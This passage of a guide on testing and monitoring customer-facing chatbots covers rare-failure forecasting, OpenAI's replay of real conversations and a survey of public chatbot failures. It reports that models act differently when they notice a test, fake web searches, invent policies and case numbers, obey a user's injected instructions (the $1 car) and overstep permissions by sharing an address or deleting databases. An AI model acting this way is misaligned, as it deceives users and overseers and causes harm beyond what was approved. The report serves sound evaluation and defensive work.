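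Next they look at what fraction of queries, S, score above any given level. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, suggests that among the highest scores ln S often falls roughly along a straight line. So if Q is a high score,

ln S(Q) = aQ + b

Here a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test. Now let Q be the score that only one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

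ln(1/n) = aQ + b

Since ln(1/n) is −ln n, this rearranges to

Q = −(ln n + b)/a

and the matching elicitation probability is exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. The scores for these two probabilities are −2.63 and −2.22, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.41 to the score. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. Extending it gives a probability of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000, so a failure that rarely appeared in the test would occur in about one of every 60 replies to that last query.

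Equation 5 in the February 2025 version of the paper has ln n − b, but the line above it implies ln n + b. With the minus sign, the example would give 99.6% instead of 1.7%. The minus sign is probably a misprint, since forecasts that inaccurate would have failed the researchers' own checks.

For those checks, a model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, and the researchers measured how likely several Claude models were to give away the information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a range of test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest single query were also within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the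 more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by far more. The error for the riskiest query, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was about fiftyfold. Forecasts this rough may still show that a problem will appear at scale, but a deployer couldn't use them to judge whether to expect two incidents a month or fifty. Jones and colleagues also admit that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the test. Most of their experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, because this is quick to calculate, and they never forecast beyond a thousandfold increase in queries.

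With this method, testers who draw 100 replies to each of 1,000 queries have 100,000 replies to grade. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples by drawing them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. If that version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, they count the reply as a thousandth of one. But they had to alter the model's internal calculations, which a shop that rents its model can't do. Eshra and colleagues need only ordinary access and as few as 200 test runs. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in real use.

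### Where more tests don't help

All these calculations assume that the test messages are a random sample of what users will send. Even small differences between test messages and real ones can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages from a public collection. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The test sets are meant to resemble attacks, so they naturally differ from ordinary use, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare them with. But if the messages that cause failures are missing from a test, passing it any number of times doesn't limit how often those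 messages will cause failures after launch. The shop's staff could write 10,000 questions about returns without including one about a buyer who has died. Large companies can miss failures in the same way, as when OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed its tests in 2025.

Tests made of single messages also don't measure how the risk of failure changes over a long conversation. If each reply has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, a conversation with 50 replies has about a one-in-200 chance. The real figure could be higher or lower because the replies are not independent. A mistake stays in the conversation history and can lead to others, and a customer who has received one favourable answer may push for another.

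Testing whole conversations is harder than testing single replies because the customer's second message depends on the first reply. A fixed script soon stops making sense, so testers usually need a person or another model to play the customer. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a method that puts a statistical limit on the chance of a catastrophic reply anywhere in a conversation. The limit applies only to conversations that follow an assumed pattern of which question comes after which, and someone still has to show that real customers follow it.

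Models can also recognise tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) gave records of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

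A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it, so the researchers also examined the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Explicit remarks about being tested for alignment appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of the samples from alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Automated graders also judged that such remarks influenced the model's decisions more in these tests than in realistic conversations. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test will look safer than it is, which matters most for tests of deception or sabotage. For a returns assistant, the greater danger is probably that test customers write clearer and more complete messages than real customers do.

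### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a good answer to several of these problems, which is to take the test messages from real use. Williams and colleagues call the method Deployment Simulation. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
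3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for grading each one, and count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the results with the forecast.

Testers don't have to imagine what users might ask, because they can use questions from real conversations. The model is also much less likely to identify a conversation as a test. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. The fifth step is unusual and probably the most valuable, because it shows whether the forecasts can be trusted.

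Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying information and included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They tracked 20 categories, eleven of which covered harmful content or conduct, such as hate, help with violence, or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

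The method still tests only one reply at a time. That reply can come late in a long conversation, so the method handles long histories better than a list of single questions does. But it can't show how a user would react to the new model's reply, or where the conversation would go next. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. This is mildly reassuring for ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence about a chatbot whose worst failures build up gradually.

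Tools make replaying harder, because if the shop replayed last month's conversations with its refund tool connected, it would pay the refunds again. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the original results, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. When a model compared real and simulated sessions, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. A small deployer would struggle to build much of this, although a tool that looks up furniture orders is easier to imitate than a programmer's whole working environment.

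### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation succeeded most clearly at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts chosen because they had caused misbehaviour before. In 13 cases over three launches, the rate of a type of harmful content changed by at least 1.5-fold. Deployment Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in 7 (54%), though percentages based on so few cases are imprecise.

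Three of the existing test's six misses were about extremist content. In all three launches, neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe replies to the test prompts, so the test could not show a change. The real rate of unsafe replies in this category rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies at one launch, fell to 0.8 at the next, and rose to 4.6 at the third. A larger sample of real conversations detected changes that the small set of difficult test prompts missed.

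The forecasts of the actual rates were also reasonably accurate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

But the largest error for GPT-5.4 was about 21-fold. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have given a smaller error, of about threefold. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system. To separate the effect of these differences from that of changes in what users asked, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. They estimate that a perfect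 imitation of the real system would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main cause.

For GPT-5.4, Deployment Simulation's average score was no better than that of assuming each category would stay at the previous model's rate, though the researchers had also predicted that it would be. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold but only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A developer cares most about the large changes, but doesn't know before release which categories those will be. Rates also change while a model is in use, often by more than they do from one model to the next, though OpenAI was changing system prompts during the same period.

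Some of the comparisons are also weaker evidence than an advance forecast would have been. The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. Later they corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing against. In the final analysis, Deployment Simulation estimated rates better than the difficult prompts did, by a margin that chance would produce about 5% of the time. For the predictions registered before release, that figure was 13%. The paper reports all of this and describes the final comparison as not confirmatory.

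The method can also find problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit found it when they later simulated that launch. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of from that period, so the evidence is a single successful test on a fairly common behaviour.

OpenAI says the method still can't measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At a million messages a day, a failure just below that limit could happen almost five times a day. If a behaviour occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million will probably miss it. OpenAI therefore continues to use red teams and targeted tests for rare but severe harms. Williams and colleagues suggest that methods like those of Jones and Angell could extend the simulation to rarer events.

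### Which deployers can use it

Deployment Simulation needs plenty of recent conversations, permission to reuse them and a working chatbot to compare with its replacement. OpenAI has all three for ChatGPT. A bank or large retailer whose chatbot has been running for a year could also have them, and could use the method when its provider replaces the model. The method would catch some of the changes in behaviour that nobody thinks to put on a checklist. The company would have to save the system prompt, retrieved documents and tool results with each conversation. Without them, the replay would differ from the real system in the way that spoiled the calculator hacking forecast.

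OpenAI's results may not carry over exactly to other companies' chatbots, because the study left out API traffic, which includes many of the chatbots that other companies deploy. A company would need to repeat the fifth step on its own traffic before relying on its forecasts.

A small shop can do a more modest version. Three months at 200 conversations a day gives about 18,000 conversations. If the shop replays one reply from each with a new model and finds no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 6,000 on the failure rate for such replies. The shop can't rule out a rare disaster this way, but it can tell whether the new model is worse than the old one at everyday returns.

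Before a first launch, there are no past conversations to replay, but public data can partly substitute for them. Williams and colleagues repeated their tests with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that people shared in 2023 and 2024 in return for free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. Tests with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

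Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found a wider range of error, with 95% of WildChat's predictions within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat is also a poor source of long conversations, since about two-thirds of their sample had only one or two user messages.

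So public conversations can help a company choose between two models, or discover that one often invents facts. They are much less useful for testing a returns assistant, because the researchers checked WildChat against general ChatGPT use, which in 2023 included few requests such as arranging a sofa collection. The shop's old emails and phone transcripts would probably be better test material, although people may write differently to a machine. The shop could also open the assistant to a small group of customers first and replay their conversations before the full launch. Jones and colleagues suggest such small trials for collecting realistic queries, but note that people may use a model in new ways once they learn what it can do.

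The same problem returns whenever the chatbot gains a new ability. If the shop connects a refund tool next spring, none of the customers in its old conversations will have known that the assistant could give them refunds. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results came from successive versions of similar models, and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

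Real conversations also don't come with correct answers. By replaying them, the shop can find the message about the dead father's sofa before the new model goes live, but the manager still has to decide what the policy is.

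## How public chatbots have failed: the recurring patterns

Companies and public bodies have been withdrawing or repairing chatbots since at least 2016. Most of the well-known failures fit one of five patterns: the chatbot invents a policy or fact, follows a user off task, says something offensive or damaging in the company's name, harms a vulnerable user, or takes an action that nobody approved.

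Nobody can specify or test everything, but that is a good defence for a deployer only if the failure was hard to foresee, and many of these failures weren't.

### Inventing a policy or fact

New York City launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in autumn 2023 to help business owners follow the city's rules. The chatbot could draw on more than 2,000 official web pages. About six months later, reporters asked it basic questions. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024), it replied that businesses could take their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal, and that landlords could reject tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is nearly always illegal.

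The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. It once correctly told a reporter that landlords must accept vouchers, but ten staff members who asked the same question all got the wrong answer, according to HackerNoon's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, a republication of the original investigation. A tester who asked only once could have gotten the right answer and missed the problem.

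The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its replies as legal or professional advice. When The Markup asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, the chatbot said yes. In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general questions about government services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found the same kind of inconsistency almost two years after the first reports. When auditors asked about disposing of business rubbish, the chatbot replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked again. It also helped with a summer camp for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old".

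A new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that a member of his transition team had read the coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city took it down in early February 2026, nearly two and a half years after launch.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that switching computers logged them out. One of them emailed support and got a reply from "Sam", an AI agent, saying that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. The policy did not exist. Several customers said they were cancelling before a co-founder explained in public that a bug had caused the logouts. Cursor refunded the customer who had emailed and began labelling AI replies to support emails. Presumably nothing in the agent's documents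 explained the logouts, since the company had only just learned of the bug, and the model made up a plausible rule.

At Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, the false information came from the company's own typo. It emailed a customer that $69.50 would now buy 24 rolls instead of 48, which would have more than doubled the price. When the customer asked about this, the company's AI agent confirmed the increase and apologised for "unclear messaging". *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company shut the agent down immediately, sent a correction and said it had fixed the root cause.

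Chatbots can also invent facts about what they have done. In April 2026 Daniel Fisk Bennett, an outdoors video maker, spent days asking Facebook's support agent to pass his case to a human. It told him it was doing so and gave him a case number. When he asked whether it had made the ticket up, it answered, "Yeah, kinda." This admission proves little by itself, because chatbots often agree with leading questions. But Mitchell adds that the agent had no way to hand a case over.

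New York, Air Canada (in its refund policy) and Who Gives A Crap (in its price list) each had access to a written rule that would have settled the case. Only Cursor's agent faced something like the sofa question, where no document contained the right answer.

### Following users off task

In December 2023, Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to describe every reply as a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new SUV for $1, and the chatbot agreed, using the wording he had given it. The dealer did not sell him the SUV and removed the chatbot.

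The model receives the dealer's instructions and the customer's message as one text, with the customer's message last. If the customer writes something that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it instead of the dealer's instructions.

In March 2026, people got the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot to answer programming questions. Mitchell notes that this caused no outrage, though Chipotle may have paid for many answers unrelated to food.

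Off-task replies do more harm when the software can act on them. In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly wrote a message in Morse code that led a trading bot linked to xAI's chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The case appears in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly summary of additions to the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms from AI.

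### Offensive or damaging replies

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It was a much older kind of system than today's LLMs. O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* describes how, within hours of the launch, a post on the forum 4chan urged users to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Some users used a "repeat after me" feature that made Tay post whatever they had written. Tay also began to write similar messages unprompted, because it learned from what people wrote to it.

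Microsoft took Tay offline less than 24 hours after launch. It deleted as many as 96,000 of Tay's tweets, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016), and blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability. The company had stress-tested Tay under various conditions beforehand, so it had not simply been careless. But Tay could publish strangers' words under Microsoft's name, and a feature like that can go wrong without a coordinated attack.

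The South Korean company Scatter Lab had a similar experience in 2021 with Lee Luda, a chatbot it had trained on billions of real chat messages. Lee Luda attracted more than 750,000 users, but the company shut it down within 20 days of its launch because it was making offensive and abusive statements.

In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a customer of the delivery company DPD, could not get its chatbot to find a missing parcel. He asked it to swear and to write a poem about how useless DPD's chatbot was, and it did both. It also called DPD the worst delivery firm in the world. DPD said an error had occurred after a system update the day before, and it switched off the chatbot's AI component. This failure also fits the off-task pattern, but the harm to DPD came from the content of the replies, which Beauchamp posted online.

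Some damaging replies come without any encouragement from the user. In early 2026 Olive, the AI agent of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, started mentioning its mother to customers. Mitchell traces this to an attempt to make Olive more personable, which Woolworths quickly reversed. The incident did no serious harm, but it again shows that an instruction about tone can affect more than how a chatbot sounds. *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (Atherton, 2026) lists a case in which Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao reportedly insulted a user who had only asked for help with faulty code. Grok's antisemitic posts of 2025 were far worse than either incident.

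### Harm to vulnerable users

Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity. Psychologists had designed it as a scripted program that led people through exercises on body image. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, asked Tessa for help and published its replies. The replies included advice to count calories, weigh herself weekly and eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned.

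The charity withdrew Tessa almost at once. Cass, the company that ran the software, had added generative AI during an upgrade. The charity said that Cass had not told it about the change and that it would not have approved it.

Tessa's advice was close to what many doctors give overweight patients, so it might well have passed a general test for harmful content. It was dangerous because the people reading it were likely to have eating disorders. The charity's chatbot originally had a scripted design, which protects against this kind of failure, but the charity lost that protection without noticing.

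In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed app for chatting with AI characters, from its App Store worldwide. The app had 11 million monthly users. *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (Sorace, 2026) reports allegations that the characters had sent sexual messages to children. Apple ended the downloads as the app's distributor; the deployer and regulators did not.

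The most serious claims in this group concern deaths. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes a California teenager who died of an overdose in 2025 after reportedly asking ChatGPT for guidance on drugs many times. Some other cases concern what a company failed to do about conversations it had already flagged, as with the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, or a model's general manner, as with GPT-4o's flattery. It is often hard to tell how much a chatbot contributed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025), which covers several reports of self-harm, warns that they do not always establish a causal link. Many of these reports rely on one family's complaint and a selection of chat logs. But when a person in crisis exchanges thousands of messages with a chatbot, the operator needs to know, whether or not the chatbot made things worse.

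### Actions nobody approved

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in 2026. He was selling a used keyboard for 15 Canadian dollars. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* reports that Muse, writing as Robb, accepted an offer of $10 and sent the buyer Robb's address. The buyer arrived that evening with his wife and daughter and messaged from outside. Muse replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming.

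Robb had given Muse the address as a pickup location and told it to keep its messages "short, casual, and human". When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". He thought this let Muse answer messages, and expected it to check with him before accepting an offer. When he asked why it had shared the address, Muse replied that it had treated the pickup location and the permission to reply automatically as permission to include the address in replies. Muse wrote this explanation afterwards, so it may not be the real cause, but neither option in the prompt specified whether Muse could share the address.

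Robb then told Muse to stop sharing his address and had friends test it. It sent the address again.

Other agents have done more damage. Atherton lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted an online course provider's production database along with its backup snapshots, and another that deleted a company's live database while working on a task for its test system. These were programming tools rather than public chatbots, but customer-facing chatbots are getting similar powers. In May 2026, Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled attackers to take over high-profile Instagram accounts, according to Atherton. A user can doubt a false statement before acting on it, but a deletion or the disclosure of an address has already happened by the time anyone questions it.

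### Would an ordinary test have found them?

Any failure looks easy to test for once it has been in the news. A fairer standard is a routine that a deployer could write without knowing about the failure in question:

- Ask the most common questions on the chatbot's subject, several times and in different words, and check the answers against the written rules.
- Ask it to leave its subject, agree to something absurd and repeat something offensive.
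- Ask for something it can't do, such as fetching a manager.
- Play the users most likely to come to harm.
- Let it act on dummy accounts and compare its actions with what the user approved.
- Repeat all of this after every change.

This requires no special expertise, and a small team could do it in a few days. The last column below applies it to twelve cases.

| Case | What it did | Stated cause | Who noticed | How long it ran | What the operator did | Would the routine have found it? |
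|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Posted racist and sexist tweets | Coordinated attack | Twitter users and the press | Under 24 hours | Withdrew it and apologised | Yes for repeated text, less likely for what it learned |
| Chevrolet dealer, 2023 | Agreed to sell a car for $1 | A user's instructions | The same user | Unclear | Removed it | Yes |
| Tessa, 2023 | Gave diet advice to people with eating disorders | A supplier's upgrade | A campaigner | Unclear | Withdrew it | Yes, after the upgrade |
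| MyCity, 2023–2026 | Told businesses they could break the law | New technology that would improve | Reporters and business owners | Nearly two and a half years | Added warnings, fixed some answers, later closed it | Yes |
| DPD, 2024 | Swore and insulted DPD | Error after an update | A customer | About a day | Switched off the AI part | Yes, after the update |
| Cursor, 2025 | Invented a one-device rule | AI error; a bug caused the logouts | Customers | Unclear | Apologised, refunded, labelled AI replies | Probably not |
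| Woolworths, 2026 | Mentioned its mother | Attempt to make it personable | Customers | Unclear | Reversed the change | Probably, after the change |
| Chipotle, 2026 | Answered programming questions | Users steered it off task | Users | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Facebook support, 2026 | Invented a case number | Unclear | A customer | Days, in one conversation | Unclear | Yes |
| Who Gives A Crap, 2026 | Confirmed a false price | Typo in a company email | A customer | One known case | Shut it down and sent a correction | Possibly |
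| Muse, 2026 | Accepted a low offer, gave out an address, claimed to be home | Broad permission | The seller, afterwards | One day | Unclear | Yes for the address |
| Talkie, 2026 | Allegedly sent sexual messages to children | Unclear | Press reports | Unclear | Apple removed it from its store | Yes, if the allegations are right |

The routine would probably have found nine of the twelve failures at least in part, not counting Talkie, where the facts are still only alleged. Robb's friends found the Muse failure with this kind of test. The routine would probably also have caught the failure at the bank Virgin Money, whose chatbot objected to the word "virgin", which customers could hardly avoid using.

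Cursor is the clearest exception. A tester could not have asked the agent about a bug that nobody had found yet, though asking about other problems that its documents didn't explain might have shown that it tends to invent reasons. Who Gives A Crap is a less clear exception. Asking an agent to confirm a wrong price is a reasonable test, but fewer testers would think of a wrong price in the company's own email.

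New York City is the hardest case to excuse. The laws on tips, cash and vouchers were already in writing, so the city could test the chatbot's answers against them without making any policy decisions first. Officials also knew about the danger: at a panel in March 2024, before the investigation came out, the small business commissioner mentioned Air Canada's chatbot and said, "That can't happen to government." A contractor on the panel said the commissioner's team had always asked, "How do we get to yes?"

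When the auditors asked for evidence of testing, the city's technology office gave them a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which did not show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The auditors recommended red teaming. The office disagreed, saying it already did this and that the chatbot was 95% to 99% accurate, but its calculation left out some of the questions. The New York City Comptroller included them all and, using the office's own grading, put accuracy at 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, had called the decision to leave the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible" in 2024 (NYU, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

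So "nobody could have specified this" is often an excuse. Someone judging an incident can ask whether the rule was already in writing and whether a simple test would have shown the chatbot breaking it. If the answer to both is yes, the deployer should have found the failure before its customers did. For the sofa, both answers are no, so it makes more sense to judge the shop on how it responds.

This counts against part of the strong claim that a chatbot is unfinished unless its deployer has a way to notice, stop and repair its failures. If most real failures were this easy to find, deployers would do better to spend their money on testing than on a standing incident response.

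The first reason not to go that far is that public cases are not a fair sample of failures. Reporters and bored customers find the failures that turn up within a few attempts. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will usually happen to someone who doesn't recognise it or doesn't publish it. The figure of nine in twelve therefore applies only to publicised failures, and the share among all failures could be much lower.

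Deployers do not always act on the failures they find. New York City knew about its chatbot's wrong answers for 22 months and left it running. Who Gives A Crap's agent made a less foreseeable mistake, and the company stopped it immediately. At DPD, Woolworths and the eating disorders charity, a later change introduced the failure, so even excellent testing before the first launch would have missed it. These cases are good evidence that deployers need to be able to notice and stop failures, although they only weakly support the claim that failures are impossible to foresee.

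### What incident databases count

Twelve anecdotes can't show how common these failures are, so the natural next source is the databases that collect such cases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit. Its editors and volunteers look for published reports of harm or near harm from AI and number each event.

The AI Incident Database held 1,597 records on 27 July 2026, according to *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026). Its editors added about 100 incidents from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, 109 from February to April, and 148 from May to July 2026. By mid-November 2026, the newest entry on its home page was number 1828, which suggests that they added about 210 more in three and a half months.

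The steep rise in recorded failures may partly reflect more record-keeping. Atherton, who compiles the roundups, explains that many new entries concern older events. For example, after noticing reports of faked videos around an election in Kosovo, he worked backwards through the local press and added a group of incidents that media elsewhere had mostly ignored. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

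Most of the entries aren't about chatbots either. Of the 148 incidents from May to July, Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation, the largest group, and only 11 under chatbots and personal harm. The total is poor evidence about customer-service chatbots because most of it is deepfakes.

Totals also depend on what counts as an incident. In September 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 17,600 "incidents and hazards", roughly eleven times as many as the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor collects its entries automatically from the news, and one of the latest was a Chinese minister's warning about AI and national security.

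Even a perfect definition would not produce a failure rate. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

conversations × failure rate × share of failures that someone publishes

and a database contains only the product. Suppose it has 100 incidents from a billion conversations. One conversation in 10,000 might have failed, with one failure in 1,000 reaching the press. Or one conversation in a million might have failed, with one failure in ten reaching the press. The database would look the same in both cases, although the failure rates differ a hundredfold. If the count doubles, chatbots may have become worse, or more people may be using them, or reporters may have become more interested.

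The share of failures that gets published is also very uneven across companies. Chincholikar and Chawla note that the database depends on media coverage, so it misses failures that companies discover internally or settle quietly. They matched 307 incidents to companies listed in the United States, and four companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) accounted for 238 of them. These companies have enormous numbers of users, but journalists also watch them closely. A furniture shop's chatbot could give wrong answers for years without appearing in any database. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses an LLM to grade the severity of the same incidents, warns of sampling bias because reporting is voluntary.

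Companies' own publications do little to fill the gap. Chincholikar and Chawla searched the reports that companies filed with the US securities regulator in the year after each of the 307 incidents. They found specific mentions of only four incidents (1.3%). No American rule required companies to report AI incidents as such, so the omissions don't show that anyone broke the law, but these filings can't replace press reports as a source of information about incidents.

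Many incidents may be missing from public records. According to Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, the news site Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI and other companies had had tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI agents. Most had caused no known harm, and many would probably not qualify for the AI Incident Database, but the total is many times the number of entries in that database.

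Only the operator can count the conversations that went well. OpenAI, for example, has estimated that 0.05% of messages to its chatbot contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which nobody could have worked out from news reports. But an operator that relies on users to point out bad answers still won't know how common they are. In July and August 2025, people asked New York's chatbot more than 2,200 questions but gave only 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction among those who responded. The city's technology office preferred to divide by all the answers, which gave about 2% but treats everyone who didn't click as satisfied. People who bother to rate an answer may be unusually annoyed, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between the two. To narrow it down, the city would have had to read a random sample of the unrated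 answers.

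## Finding failures after launch: logs, monitors and user reports

Suppose a large furniture retailer runs the same returns assistant as the small shop, and customers start 200,000 conversations with it a day. One is with the customer whose dresser drawer fell on her son's foot. The assistant arranges the return as before, but the retailer badly needs to know about the drawer.

### What to record

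Once the customer closes the chat window, the retailer has only whatever the application saved. A useful log entry for her conversation would look something like this:

| What the application records | Example | What it helps staff find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time and a random conversation number | 14:07, number 83911 | Which conversation a complaint refers to |
| Prompt version | Returns prompt 41 | Whether a recent edit caused the problem |
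| Model version and settings | The provider's dated model name, temperature 0.5 | Whether the provider changed something |
| Messages and replies | The full text | Whether the reply was right |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, version 12 | What the model had to work with |
| Tool calls and their results | Looked up the order, booked a collection | What the assistant did, as opposed to what it said it did |
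| Filter decisions | Input passed, output passed | Whether a filter examined the text and let it through |
| Monitors that checked the conversation | Refund judge only | Whether anything could have noticed |

The prompt version is one of the easiest things to log and probably one of the most useful. Several of the failures at well-known companies followed a change, and a team that records versions needs only minutes to compare the replies from before and after a change.

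The retrieved documents matter because they help show whether a bad reply came from the search or the model. If the search found the retailer's page on dangerous products and the model ignored it, someone should change the prompt or the model, but if the search never found the page, someone should fix the search. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend judging the two steps separately in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They also warn that a good final reply can hide repeated tool calls or an unsafe action along the way.

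Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, would go further and store each retrieved passage with its source, its age and a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the text). They would also check tool results for odd contents, such as an instruction in a field that should contain only "true" or "false". They argue that attacks on these applications are a normal operating condition, so the records have to exist before anyone knows they will be needed. This is a position paper, and it doesn't measure how many attacks these checks would catch. Most of them wouldn't help with the drawer, since nobody is attacking the retailer.

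### What could notice the problem

The retailer could use several kinds of detector to examine the log, and it learns about some failures in other ways. The table compares these methods on two cases, the falling drawer and the late refund for the dead father's sofa.

| Detector | How soon | The falling drawer | The late refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | Immediately | Missed unless someone listed the right words | Flagged along with every other refund |
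| Trained classifier | Immediately | Caught if its training examples included injuries | Probably missed, because it reads like an ordinary refund |
| LLM as judge | Seconds to hours | Caught if its instructions mention safety | Caught if it compares the reply with the 30-day rule |
| Clustering | Days or weeks | Caught once enough customers mention drawers | Possibly visible as a group of bereaved customers |
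| User reports | Days, if ever | Unlikely, since she got her return | Unlikely, since she got her refund |
| Staff | Days | Caught if a clerk reads why she returned it | Caught if a clerk checks the dates |
| Press and social media | Weeks, if ever | Possible after a serious injury | Possible if the retailer breaks the promise |

**Keyword rules** cost almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why they flagged a message. But rules that look for "injury" or "hurt" would miss the customer's message, which contains neither word. If a furniture retailer adds "foot" to the list, the rules will also flag every message that mentions a footstool.

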